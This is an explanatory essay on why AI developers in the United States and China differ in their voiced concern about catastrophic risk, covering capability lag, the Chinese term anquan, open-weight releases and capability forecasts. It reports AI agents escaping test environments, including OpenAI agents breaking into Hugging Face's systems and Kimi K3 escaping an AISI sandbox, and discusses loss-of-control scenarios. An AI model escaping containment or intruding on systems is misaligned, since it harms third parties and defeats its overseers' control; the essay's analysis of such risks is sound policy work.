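# Why AI developers in different countries differ in their concern about catastrophic risk

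## What differs between countries and how concern is measured

Companies in the United States, China and Europe build large AI models by much the same methods, but their leaders describe the dangers very differently. In September 2026 the heads of three American developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, called for moderating the pace of work on the most advanced systems. Researchers at Anthropic had warned that such systems could escape human control and even cause human extinction. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that the state newspaper China Daily called the appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and that a foreign ministry spokesman in Beijing warned against fearmongering. Both replies came from the Chinese state, so they are poor evidence of what engineers at Chinese companies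 think.

### Developers and terms

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given date and the few companies that build them. In the United States these are chiefly OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), with Meta and SpaceXAI close behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes two kinds of Chinese developer, technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of startups, including DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Another startup, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models. Most of these Chinese companies release their best systems as open-weight models, meaning that they publish the trained parameters and anyone can run and alter them. Europe's best-known independent developer is Mistral AI in France. Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country because it belongs to an American company but has its headquarters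 in London.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as a mass-casualty attack that AI made possible, or a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Official texts in China also describe loss of control. A framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

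Recursive self-improvement is AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. People call the runaway version an intelligence explosion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work people do, but definitions vary. In 2024, four US senators acknowledged that there was no agreed threshold for it. Two people who give different dates for AGI may therefore be using different definitions.

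### How far Chinese systems trail

A developer's capability lag is the number of months by which its best system trails the best in the world. An evaluator measures it by finding when a leading model first reached the trailing model's score and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on that index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 trailed by five months. The uncertainty interval around Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so averages over many models are more reliable than any single comparison.

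Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. That figure covers models up to December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points. But it also calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months, not four. The mismatch may arise because the frontier moves in jumps, but it is still a reason not to put much weight on a difference of a month or two.

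The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined hacking ability in July 2026 and estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities and says the result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026. The gap remained with a later open-weight model,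 GLM-5.3, which Epoch's Alexander Barry places six to seven months behind the closed frontier in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which is about six months older. Z.ai rated the model's coding ability more favorably, placing it between two much more recent versions of Claude. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which campaigns for open models. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete.

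Some observers think the gap between American and Chinese models has almost closed. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said in June that the American lead was six to nine months. Both estimates can be right, although Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* treats them as rival answers. Stanford measured a difference in scores and Sacks described a difference in time, and when the best models are improving quickly, a small gap in scores can still take months to close.

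Public release dates probably understate the American lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release quickly. It adds about two months to the American lead to account for this, a figure that is the writer's personal estimate. The same article estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not build on American progress, for instance through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

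Chinese models also fell in the rankings in the second half of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index from Artificial Analysis, against 65 for the best American one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* raised the possibility of a nine-month lag as access to chips and distillation tightens. The article relies partly on Barry's figure, which covers only hacking, but treats it as a measure of general intelligence. Six or seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag for the period as a whole, though the upper end is less certain than the lower.

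### Lag and level

Capability level is what a developer's own best system can do, regardless of what others have built. It is easy to confuse with lag, but the two can move in different directions. Kimi K2.6 was months behind the frontier when it was released, but its index score is slightly higher than that of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, a company that stays seven months behind also gains 14 points a year.

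The idea that Chinese developers are less concerned because they are behind can support two different predictions. If developers start to worry when their own systems reach a certain level of power, Chinese developers should come to sound as American ones did at that level, with a delay of some months. If companies that are behind worry less because they are focused on catching up, their concern should stay low for as long as they are behind, however powerful their systems become.

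The simplest version of the first prediction already looks doubtful. In 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole. GPT-4, the leading model that spring, scores about 126 on Epoch's index. Chinese models have since scored higher. DeepSeek's R1 reached 139 in January 2025, and Kimi K2.6 is 12 points above that. If having a model as capable as GPT-4 were enough to make a company's leaders issue such warnings, Chinese leaders would have had reason to issue them too. However, Amodei was talking about future systems, and his forecast of them may matter more than anything his company had built by then.

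### Held, voiced and acted-on concern

AI developers can differ in what they believe about catastrophic risk (held concern), what they say about it (voiced concern) and what they do about it (acted-on concern). Most comparisons between countries rely on public statements, which show only voiced concern. Anonymous surveys come closer to measuring held concern. Safety ratings of companies are mostly based on what the companies publish and do.

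The three do not always match. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights because of cybersecurity risk, a decision that a tally of speeches by Chinese executives would miss. A company's silence is even harder to interpret. Researchers said that Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a closed test environment at AISI in August 2026, and Moonshot did not answer Reuters' request for comment. But Anthropic and OpenAI also did not immediately answer when Reuters asked about a Chinese minister's claim that their models endangered China's infrastructure, and that does not show that Anthropic is unconcerned about risk.

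### What *anquan* covers

Differences in language can also make comparisons misleading. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and in official use it extends to the security of the political order. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw the pledge as a sign of surprising agreement between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophe.

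Alex Colville of the China Media Project objects that the signatories meant something different by the word. Ten of the seventeen companies contributed to a national standard that the internet regulator released in March 2025. It lists 31 *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A body involved in the drafting helped write one set of sample questions. The set tests whether a model treats the democratisation of Taiwan as "undermining national unity", so a model that refuses to discuss Taiwan counts as safer.

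Colville's warning is sound, but it does not justify excluding every Chinese document that mentions *anquan*. A 2024 standard from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, forbids content that violates socialist values and also tells providers to be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. A count of statements about catastrophic risk will be too high if it includes every *anquan* document and too low if it dismisses them all as censorship, so it has to be based on the hazards each text names.

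### Whether there is much to explain

Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. In September 2026 he told reporters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. CNA describes a similar contrast, in which the American debate is about whether AI might threaten human existence, while Chinese policymakers treat AI as powerful but governable.

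Two comparisons of documents are relevant to Tse's claim. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, searched for public statements by prominent technical and policy figures, using Chinese keywords such as those for "AGI", "existential risk" and "alignment". They found that some of these figures in both the US and China feared AGI, intelligence explosions and systems beyond human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked why a superintelligence should be kind to humans who are unkind to other forms of life.

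This shows that such views exist in China and that eminent people hold them, but not how common they are, since the search kept only statements that acknowledged extreme risk, as the paper notes. On existential risk in particular, it refers to an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars. The Chinese statements quoted on safety come from academics and standards bodies, while the American ones come from legislators and from Amodei, who runs a frontier company, along with Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal. The quotations therefore provide almost no evidence of what Chinese developers think.

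In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used a more systematic method. They gathered 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, read them line by line in the original languages, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each covered. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each side told its audience at home. Two of them then independently graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

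Agreement was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how a system works. It was moderate on bias, robustness, interpretability, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. Dangerous capabilities matter most here. Both sides mention chemical and biological weapons, but one Chinese testing body classifies hazardous chemicals as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography, while the American texts focus on how much an AI would add to an attacker's abilities. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI that acts autonomously, copies itself or evades human oversight, but they call this "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue" in the United States.

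So the agreement is strongest on everyday faults and weakens as the subject approaches loss of control. The evidence has weaknesses, however. Only 22 of the 189 American passages come from companies, compared with 115 of the 241 Chinese ones, and the American side relies heavily on one executive order by President Biden, which has since been rescinded. The collection also predates the Chinese framework of September 2024, which includes a loss-of-control scenario. It is not wholly independent of Tse either, since a Concordia report was one of the two sources for the government documents. Tse may well be right that experts in the two countries recognise the same dangers, but there is still a difference in priority, and that difference may matter most when a company is deciding whether to delay a model.

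### The parts of concern

It helps to split a person's concern about catastrophe into three factors:

**concern = capability forecast × conditional danger × weight given to the outcome**

The capability forecast is how likely a person thinks AI is to reach a given level of capability by a given date. Conditional danger is the person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe if AI reaches that level. The weight is how much that outcome matters to the person compared with other things, such as economic growth or national strength. Voicing the concern is a further step, which depends on what the person stands to gain or lose by speaking and on whose job it is to speak.

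The four main explanations for the difference between countries each involve a different part of this. If developers behind the frontier do not expect dangerous systems soon, their capability forecast is lower. Watching their own model break out of a test environment might also raise their estimate of the conditional danger, so being behind the frontier could affect that factor too. Developers who hold the separability view think that how capable AI is and how much it changes or harms society are largely separate questions, so they will put the conditional danger low even if they expect very capable AI. If developers' values differ, the weight differs. Differences in institutions can leave all three factors the same and affect only who speaks, and sometimes who acts. Tse's difference in priority would be a difference in weight, and his difference in framing would mostly be a difference in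 how concern is voiced.

Asking separately how likely dangerously powerful AI is to arrive and how likely catastrophe is if it does can reveal differences that a general question about worry would miss. Suppose one engineer thinks such AI has a 5% chance of arriving within ten years and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. A colleague puts those chances at 50% and 1%. Both estimate a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, so if they give that outcome equal weight, a survey that asked only how worried they were would show no difference between them. If a new model then convinced both that arrival was 50% likely, the first engineer's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 5%, while the colleague's would stay at 0.5%. Real opinions are less tidy, since people who come to expect powerful AI sooner may also think there is less time to prepare, and so consider catastrophe more likely if it arrives.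 The engineer at 5% may also sound no more worried than the colleague at 0.5% if the engineer's company leaves public warnings to a ministry.

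## The case that developers behind the frontier do not yet meet the risks

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, offered this explanation to reporters in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. He suggested that American companies may be able to perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026), he then said that Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". He hedged both statements with "maybe" and added that developing AI had to be balanced with managing its risks.

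As Stan (2026) points out in *‘Speed up their pace’*, Xu began with computing power. He said American companies have so much of it that "maybe only they themselves know where they are". Huawei has a commercial interest in that argument because it is China's main domestic supplier of hardware for training advanced AI. Xu had also emphasized China's shortage of computing power at the same annual conference two years earlier, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Rotating Chairman Xu Zhijun* (2024). But he also said on 17 September that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet existing demand, so he had little to gain immediately from more orders.

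People who don't sell hardware say similar things. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that staff at American labs "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster. The Journal's article, which Mint ran in India as *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), also describes engineers at leading Chinese labs who think an existential threat is distant because the technology is still so immature.

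### How exposure could produce concern

This explanation requires some dangerous behaviour to appear only above a certain level of capability. The company with the most capable system would then see it first, in tests or internal use, and the staff who see it would grow worried. Engineers at companies further behind would see nothing like it in their own models and would still consider the danger speculative.

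The main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column published in The Korea Times, Catherine Thorbecke credits the incident with starting the current argument about safety. No Chinese developer has reported an incident of similar scale, and Xu suggests that none has had a system capable of one.

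Such behaviour might appear quite suddenly because a break-in takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can end it. AISI simulates a network attack with 32 steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes the whole attack with probability *p*³². That is less than one run in a thousand at *p* = 0.8, about 3% at 0.9, and 52% at 0.98. Real agents can retry after a mistake, so their success rate rises less steeply with *p*. Still, a company whose model is at 0.8 could run hundreds of tests and never see a successful attack, while a company whose model is at 0.98 would see one in about half of its runs.

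Whether a developer sees a danger also depends on how many times it runs its model. Suppose a model tries to escape its test environment once in 10,000 runs. A company that runs it 100,000 times should expect to see about ten attempts, while a company that has the computing power for only 5,000 runs has a 39% chance of seeing at least one. A developer with little computing power might therefore miss a danger that its own model already poses, which makes Xu's argument stronger than if it rested on capability alone.

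There is some evidence that danger rises with capability. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, summarised a study in which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models. The researchers found that models trained to reason at length were generally more capable and, partly for that reason, less safe.

The evidence that developers worry because they have seen the danger is weaker. In 2015, three years before OpenAI's first GPT model, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes as typical of the American debate. He cannot have been reacting to anything he had seen in a test, and Amodei's Senate warning of 2023 also came before the incidents. Exposure therefore cannot explain how the concern began, though it may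 explain why American warnings grew louder in the summer of 2026.

### Computing power and the pressure to catch up

The shortage Xu described is severe. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. Interconnected, a newsletter whose writer toured Chinese labs in the spring of 2026, reports that researchers were stunned when the visitors told them how many chips OpenAI has per researcher.

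In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures, but they did not expect it to overtake Western hardware. A year later, engineers still described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports from China's main AI conference. Chinese companies therefore train their strongest models largely on foreign chips that they access through partners abroad.

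A shortage of computing power can make the worst dangers seem remote. Chan argues that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but expect takeoff to be a long way off because they have little computing power and progress more slowly. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated". Because their computing power was limited, they saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models.

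The shortage of computing power may also lead labs to skip tests that would reveal a danger. Several people at Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that a lab short of resources is more likely to cut corners, and that the United States would let China have more computing power if it cared about safety. They want the export controls lifted, so they have a reason to say this. The way labs divide their chips also suggests that scarcity only partly explains a lack of testing. Interconnected reports that some labs split their chips 3:1:1 between research, the main training run and later refinement, which leaves 60% of their computing power for experiments. Testing a finished model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so a lab that does little safety testing has mostly chosen to run other experiments.

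That choice is easier to understand in a company that is trying to catch up. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, one of China's AI leaders hoped that younger researchers could concentrate on breakthroughs if they were under less pressure to constantly deliver products. Lingua Sinica found companies rushing agents to market while their technicians were still struggling to control them. The government also pushes companies to move faster. According to Mint, Beijing was alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, and responded by pushing Chinese companies to match it.

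But competition cannot be the whole explanation, because American companies also compete fiercely with one another and some of their leaders still issue warnings. For a follower, though, slowing down may look like giving up on ever reaching the front.

### Whether followers see the risk or hear about it

People who cite the lag may mean that developers behind the frontier do not see the risk in their own systems, that they cannot know about it, or that their releases add little risk because a stronger system already exists. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

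Chinese developers have evidently seen milder forms of the risk, though they have no direct experience of an attack as serious as the one in July. A developer who trains agents at a Chinese company told Lingua Sinica that the main challenge was to stop the agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, and technicians at the labs had been working on the problem for months before the internet regulator issued its opinions on agents. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways, as Thorbecke notes. Kimi K3's escape from a test environment is closer still to what happened at OpenAI.

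The idea that developers behind the frontier cannot know about the risk is much harder to defend, because Anthropic and other developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, how the company tested it and what went wrong. In *Mandate of AI* (2026), Afra Wang reports that people in China were discussing the 245-page card for Claude Mythos Preview online and trying to work out how advanced the model was, though they could not use it. All the Chinese researchers she met used Anthropic's public models through workarounds. The developer with the hacking agent had drawn on the work of METR, an American organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own.

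The accounts by Wang, Lingua Sinica, Interconnected and Understanding AI all come from the same tour, on which the companies were trying to impress their visitors, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence. But other sources agree with them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast episode about a separate visit in July, describes a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to survey the American safety debate and report on it daily. At the launch of a safety research hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the presenters' slides credited METR and AISI. Chinese state media covered the attack on Hugging Face widely, Chan writes, and a senior official at the internet regulator cited the American breakouts when he warned of "extreme loss of control". The general warnings were already known in China, and Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists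 think about risks from AI?* calls it "quite silly" to assume that nobody there is discussing them.

The leading developers do keep some of what they know inside their companies. They choose what to include in a system card, and models still in internal use may not have one yet. Xu's remark that only the Americans know where they are is fair for those models. OpenAI said in the same week that it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. If it does, the remark would become less true.

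Distrust may be a more serious obstacle. An engineer can read a report from Anthropic and not believe it, especially when the state press describes the company's warnings as a scheme to hold China back. The Global Times, another state newspaper, argued in a passage quoted by CNA that excluding China from AI innovation would raise its "trial-and-error costs" and the risk of losing control. That argument only makes sense if followers can learn from what leaders discover.

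Some followers may know about the dangers and expect the leaders to deal with them. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. He says they think they can piggyback on the hard work American labs are doing on alignment and security. This is a sensible way to save on research, since a published training method works for anyone who can apply it. It works less well for protections that depend on the company running the model, such as monitoring what users do and cutting off those who misuse it. A developer that publishes its weights cannot do either when other people run the model on their own machines.

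### Whether a weaker release adds risk

A developer could accept everything that American companies report and still think that releasing its own model would be harmless. If a stronger model is already available, anyone who wants to do damage will use that one. On this argument, a release should be judged by the risk it adds, which is the chance of harm if the company releases its model minus the chance if it does not. A developer behind the frontier would then add almost no risk by releasing its model.

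The argument is sound when attackers can use the stronger model as freely as the weaker one, but often they cannot. For example, a closed frontier model might be able to help with a certain attack 60% of the time but have safeguards that block 95% of attempts, so an attacker who uses it succeeds 3% of the time. If a follower then releases an open-weight model that could help only 30% of the time, and the attacker strips out its safeguards, the success rate rises from 3% to 30%, although the new model is half as capable. If the stronger model had been open and unprotected from the start, the attacker would already have been succeeding 60% of the time, and the follower's release would not have raised the success rate.

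The figures are invented, but real safeguards differ in the same direction. An episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution cites Concordia AI's ratings of 47 models and research by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Both put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead on safety. Gleave finds their models the hardest to talk out of their safeguards, followed by Google's and xAI's, and then the Chinese models. Anthropic sponsored the episode but produced neither set of results. The host adds that Chinese officials may be relaxed about open weights because they believe they could remove a dangerous model from the Chinese internet. No other government could do that, so even if China succeeded, the release would be permanent everywhere else.

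An open release can also reduce risk. Graylin and colleagues report that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 helped with the defence during the Hugging Face incident after an American model refused to help. But a model that helps defenders when others refuse may help attackers just as readily, so it is unclear from this incident whether open releases reduce risk more than they increase it.

The added-risk argument also has little bearing on accidents. Attackers choose between models, so a weaker one may go unused, but every company that runs autonomous agents has its own chance of losing control of them. If ten companies each had a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. An eleventh such company would add almost another percentage point, even if its model were the weakest.

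### What a lag of four to seven months allows

If followers lag by four to seven months, they would gain the abilities behind the July 2026 incident between November 2026 and February 2027. Leaders use models internally before release, which could make these dates later. ChinaTalk's rough allowance of two months for this would move them to between January and April 2027. A follower might also reach the same capability and never have the same accident, because it trains its agents differently or contains them better.

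Even the later dates leave little time. Suppose a company needs eight months to build a secure environment for testing agents and to train people to watch them. If it starts on the day it hears about the leader's accident, and its own agents can do the same seven months later, it will finish a month late, or eight months late if it waits for an accident of its own. A follower benefits from the lag only if it treats the leader's accident as a warning instead of waiting to see the danger for itself.

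Developers behind the frontier can also be harmed by systems they did not build. Hugging Face, for example, had not trained the agents that broke into it. Chan reports that the head of China's main security agency, pointing to recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, has warned that AI-led attacks could threaten the country's critical infrastructure. A Chinese engineer who believed him would have reason to worry even if Chinese models never improved again.

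Defenders of the exposure view could reply that they are explaining how people feel, not claiming that the feeling is wise. This is plausible as psychology, since people often react more strongly to what happens in their own building than to what they read about, and it fits the engineers who told the Wall Street Journal that the threat seemed distant. But an engineer who believed the American reports and considered that the lag was only a few months would not call the threat distant. Anyone who has thought about the matter and still calls it distant must doubt the reports, expect the gap to widen, or have in mind a danger well beyond anything that happened in July. The Moonshot technicians had such a danger in mind, since they were talking about superintelligence.

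### Whether developers should speed up to feel the risks

Xu's advice has some merit. Companies that build frontier models learn things about testing them that outsiders struggle to learn, as Paul Triolo argues in his part of the report by Graylin and colleagues. Evaluators need to see a model at different stages of training and understand how later adjustments change it, which is difficult when they can access only the finished model. Chinese researchers might well become better at safety if they had stronger systems to study.

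Xu's conclusion still does not follow from his premise. A developer seven months behind the frontier that keeps pace with it will reach today's frontier in seven months and face whatever dangers are there. To arrive in half the time, it would have to improve twice as fast, which would only leave it three and a half months less to prepare. Followers also have less reason to speed up because they are already learning about the risks by reading the system cards and borrowing METR's methods.

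Seeing a danger does not reliably make anyone more careful, either. Mythos led Beijing to push for a Chinese equivalent, and Z.ai said in August that it had produced one. In July, the company's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees that Z.ai would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself. He also promised what he called "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI systems reach their decisions. If Z.ai spends that money, it will come close to the balance Xu asked for, but so far it has only announced a plan.

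Thorbecke thinks acceleration is the wrong response for both the United States and China. She argues that if Chinese systems are only months behind, similar incidents will probably happen in China eventually. She would prefer that companies and researchers exchange information directly, because the channel for reporting AI incidents that came out of the September summit between Trump and Xi helps only after something has gone wrong. Direct exchange would let Chinese developers learn what OpenAI's staff learned in July without repeating the accident, provided they believed what the Americans told them.

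## Whether disagreements about safety are disagreements about capability

Two engineers can read the same report of the Hugging Face attack and worry about it to different degrees because one expects AI to do the work of a whole research laboratory within a few years and the other expects better chatbots. Perhaps most disagreements about safety are like this, and people who agreed on what AI will be able to do, and when, would largely agree on how dangerous it is. If so, Chinese and American developers differ about safety mainly because they expect different capabilities, and their concern should converge when their forecasts do.

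### The thesis and its premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. The harm an AI system can do depends on what it is able to do. A system that cannot plan an attack or copy itself cannot cause the catastrophes that require those abilities.
2. People who expect the same capabilities by the same date will put roughly the same odds on catastrophe if those capabilities arrive.
3. They will also give a catastrophe roughly the same weight against other things they care about.
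4. People who disagree about the danger today do have different capability forecasts, and the less worried ones expect less.

If people who make the same forecast of AI capabilities also agree on how dangerous those capabilities would be and how much weight to give a catastrophe, then only differences in forecasts can explain why some people worry more than others.

Almost everyone accepts that the harm AI could do depends on what it is able to do. It is much less obvious that people who agree about what AI will be able to do will also agree about how dangerous it will be. That claim becomes true by definition, and therefore useless, if "able to defeat every human attempt to stop it" counts as a capability, because two people who agree that AI will have that capability already agree on most of the danger. For the claim to be worth testing, capability has to mean performance on tasks that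 can be described without mentioning catastrophe, such as doing all the work of a good scientist.

Suppose person A thinks there is a 60% chance of a very powerful AI system by 2035 and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is built. Person B thinks such a system is unlikely but would be just as dangerous. Person C also puts the chance of such a system at 60% but thinks it would be much safer.

| | Chance of the system by 2035 | Chance of catastrophe if it comes | Overall chance now | Estimate once the system arrives |
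|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| C | 60% | 1.7% | about 1% | 1.7% |

Like the two engineers in the first section, B and C would sound equally worried today but would disagree once the system existed. Only B's disagreement with A was about capability.

Most real people probably fall somewhere between B and C. D, for example, gives a 25% chance that the system arrives and a 4% chance of catastrophe if it does, which also makes 1% overall. A's overall estimate is six times D's. They differ by a factor of 2.4 on whether the system will arrive (60% against 25%) and by a factor of 2.5 on the chance of catastrophe if it does (10% against 4%), so about half of their disagreement is about capability.

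One can tell B from C by asking how dangerous the system would be if it existed. Company leaders seldom volunteer an answer, but researchers have answered this question in some surveys.

### Whether Chinese developers are like B

Kyle Chan writes that Chinese companies expect takeoff (the point where progress might escape human control) to be a long way off, which amounts to a claim that their developers resemble B. He writes that American leaders, by contrast, believe takeoff could be around the corner. He adds that Chinese policymakers seem to share the companies' outlook, which is why they concentrate on securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. He also asks why China would agree to slow down if it does not think a crisis is imminent.

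This is a clear application of the thesis, but it doesn't specify whose takeoff is far off. A shortage of chips in China gives a Chinese engineer good reason to think that Chinese companies will not reach takeoff soon, but no reason to think the same of OpenAI. A runaway American system would endanger people in Beijing too, so the forecast explains the lack of concern only if Chinese developers also think that American leaders are wrong about their own companies. Some may well think so, but the shortage of computing power does not explain that belief.

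Chan does not name any Chinese company leader who holds the view he describes. Remarks by the Moonshot technicians and by the engineers who told the Wall Street Journal that the threat was distant give it some support. Chan also observes that two large-scale risks have recently received special attention in China, AI-led cyberattacks and AI that operates beyond human control. American models had just demonstrated both. B would react this way, because a demonstration changes a capability forecast, but so might someone who had underestimated the conditional danger.

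### What company leaders forecast

The best-known leaders' public forecasts do not fit Chan's view, which implies that Chinese leaders should give later dates for powerful AI than American ones do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years and would come within our lifetimes. That September, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and 3,000 days is a little over eight years. In October, Amodei wrote that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Amodei's earliest date is the same as Liang's, and Altman's guess falls within Liang's range.

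Other Chinese leaders have been just as ambitious. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Tang Jie plans for Z.ai to spend two years on AI that can improve itself. That plan is even harder to reconcile with a belief that self-improvement is remote, although a company can work on something without expecting to finish it soon.

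These statements are few, some are two years old, and the speakers do not mean the same thing by their terms. Amodei's powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, while Liang did not define AGI. Founders who need to attract engineers also have a reason to promise AGI, whatever they privately expect. Still, the statements count against the simplest version of the thesis. Chan himself says that the founders of Chinese AI companies do not issue warnings like Altman's of 2015, yet some of those founders aim to build AGI and expect it within about a decade. We cannot tell from their forecasts whether they think AGI would pose little danger if it were built, as C does, or are as worried as A and do not say so.

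Tang is an exception, since he also promised to spend heavily on safety. His promise fits the view that leaders worry more about risk when they expect AI to become more capable, but one leader is weak evidence.

### Forecasts of what happens after AGI

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, has a reply under which both the thesis and Chan's account could be true. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, she argues that when people expected AGI used to predict whether they were worried, but no longer does, because many sceptics now expect AGI within ten years and some think it is already here. She thinks the disagreement is "secretly still mostly about timelines", but about how long it will take to get from AGI to a transformed physical world.

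Cotra's measure is the speed of progress in technologies such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields in 2028. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will improve itself to far beyond human ability within months, and will then produce in months, weeks or even days technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On what Cotra calls the slow view, the change takes years because AI must also automate the physical side of its own production, including the factories. She suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated research will speed up science modestly or only keep it from slowing down.

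The stakes depend on what AGI can do. If a six-month lead in AI produces weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's, the first country to build AGI could impose its will on all the others. If AI can easily design both a plague and the machines it needs to survive without people, it could exterminate humanity. If neither is true, AGI would matter much less. Cotra adds that people who predict the earliest dates for AGI are often forecasting a weaker version of it, which makes the wait between AGI and superintelligence look longer than they expect.

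In China's case, this makes Liang's forecast compatible with Chan's account, because a developer can expect AGI by 2034 and still think a runaway process is remote. But Cotra offers her description of the sceptics as a suspicion, without measurements to support it. Her yardstick also reflects more than AI capability, since how fast batteries and spacecraft improve depends partly on how quickly people build factories, grant permits and buy the products.

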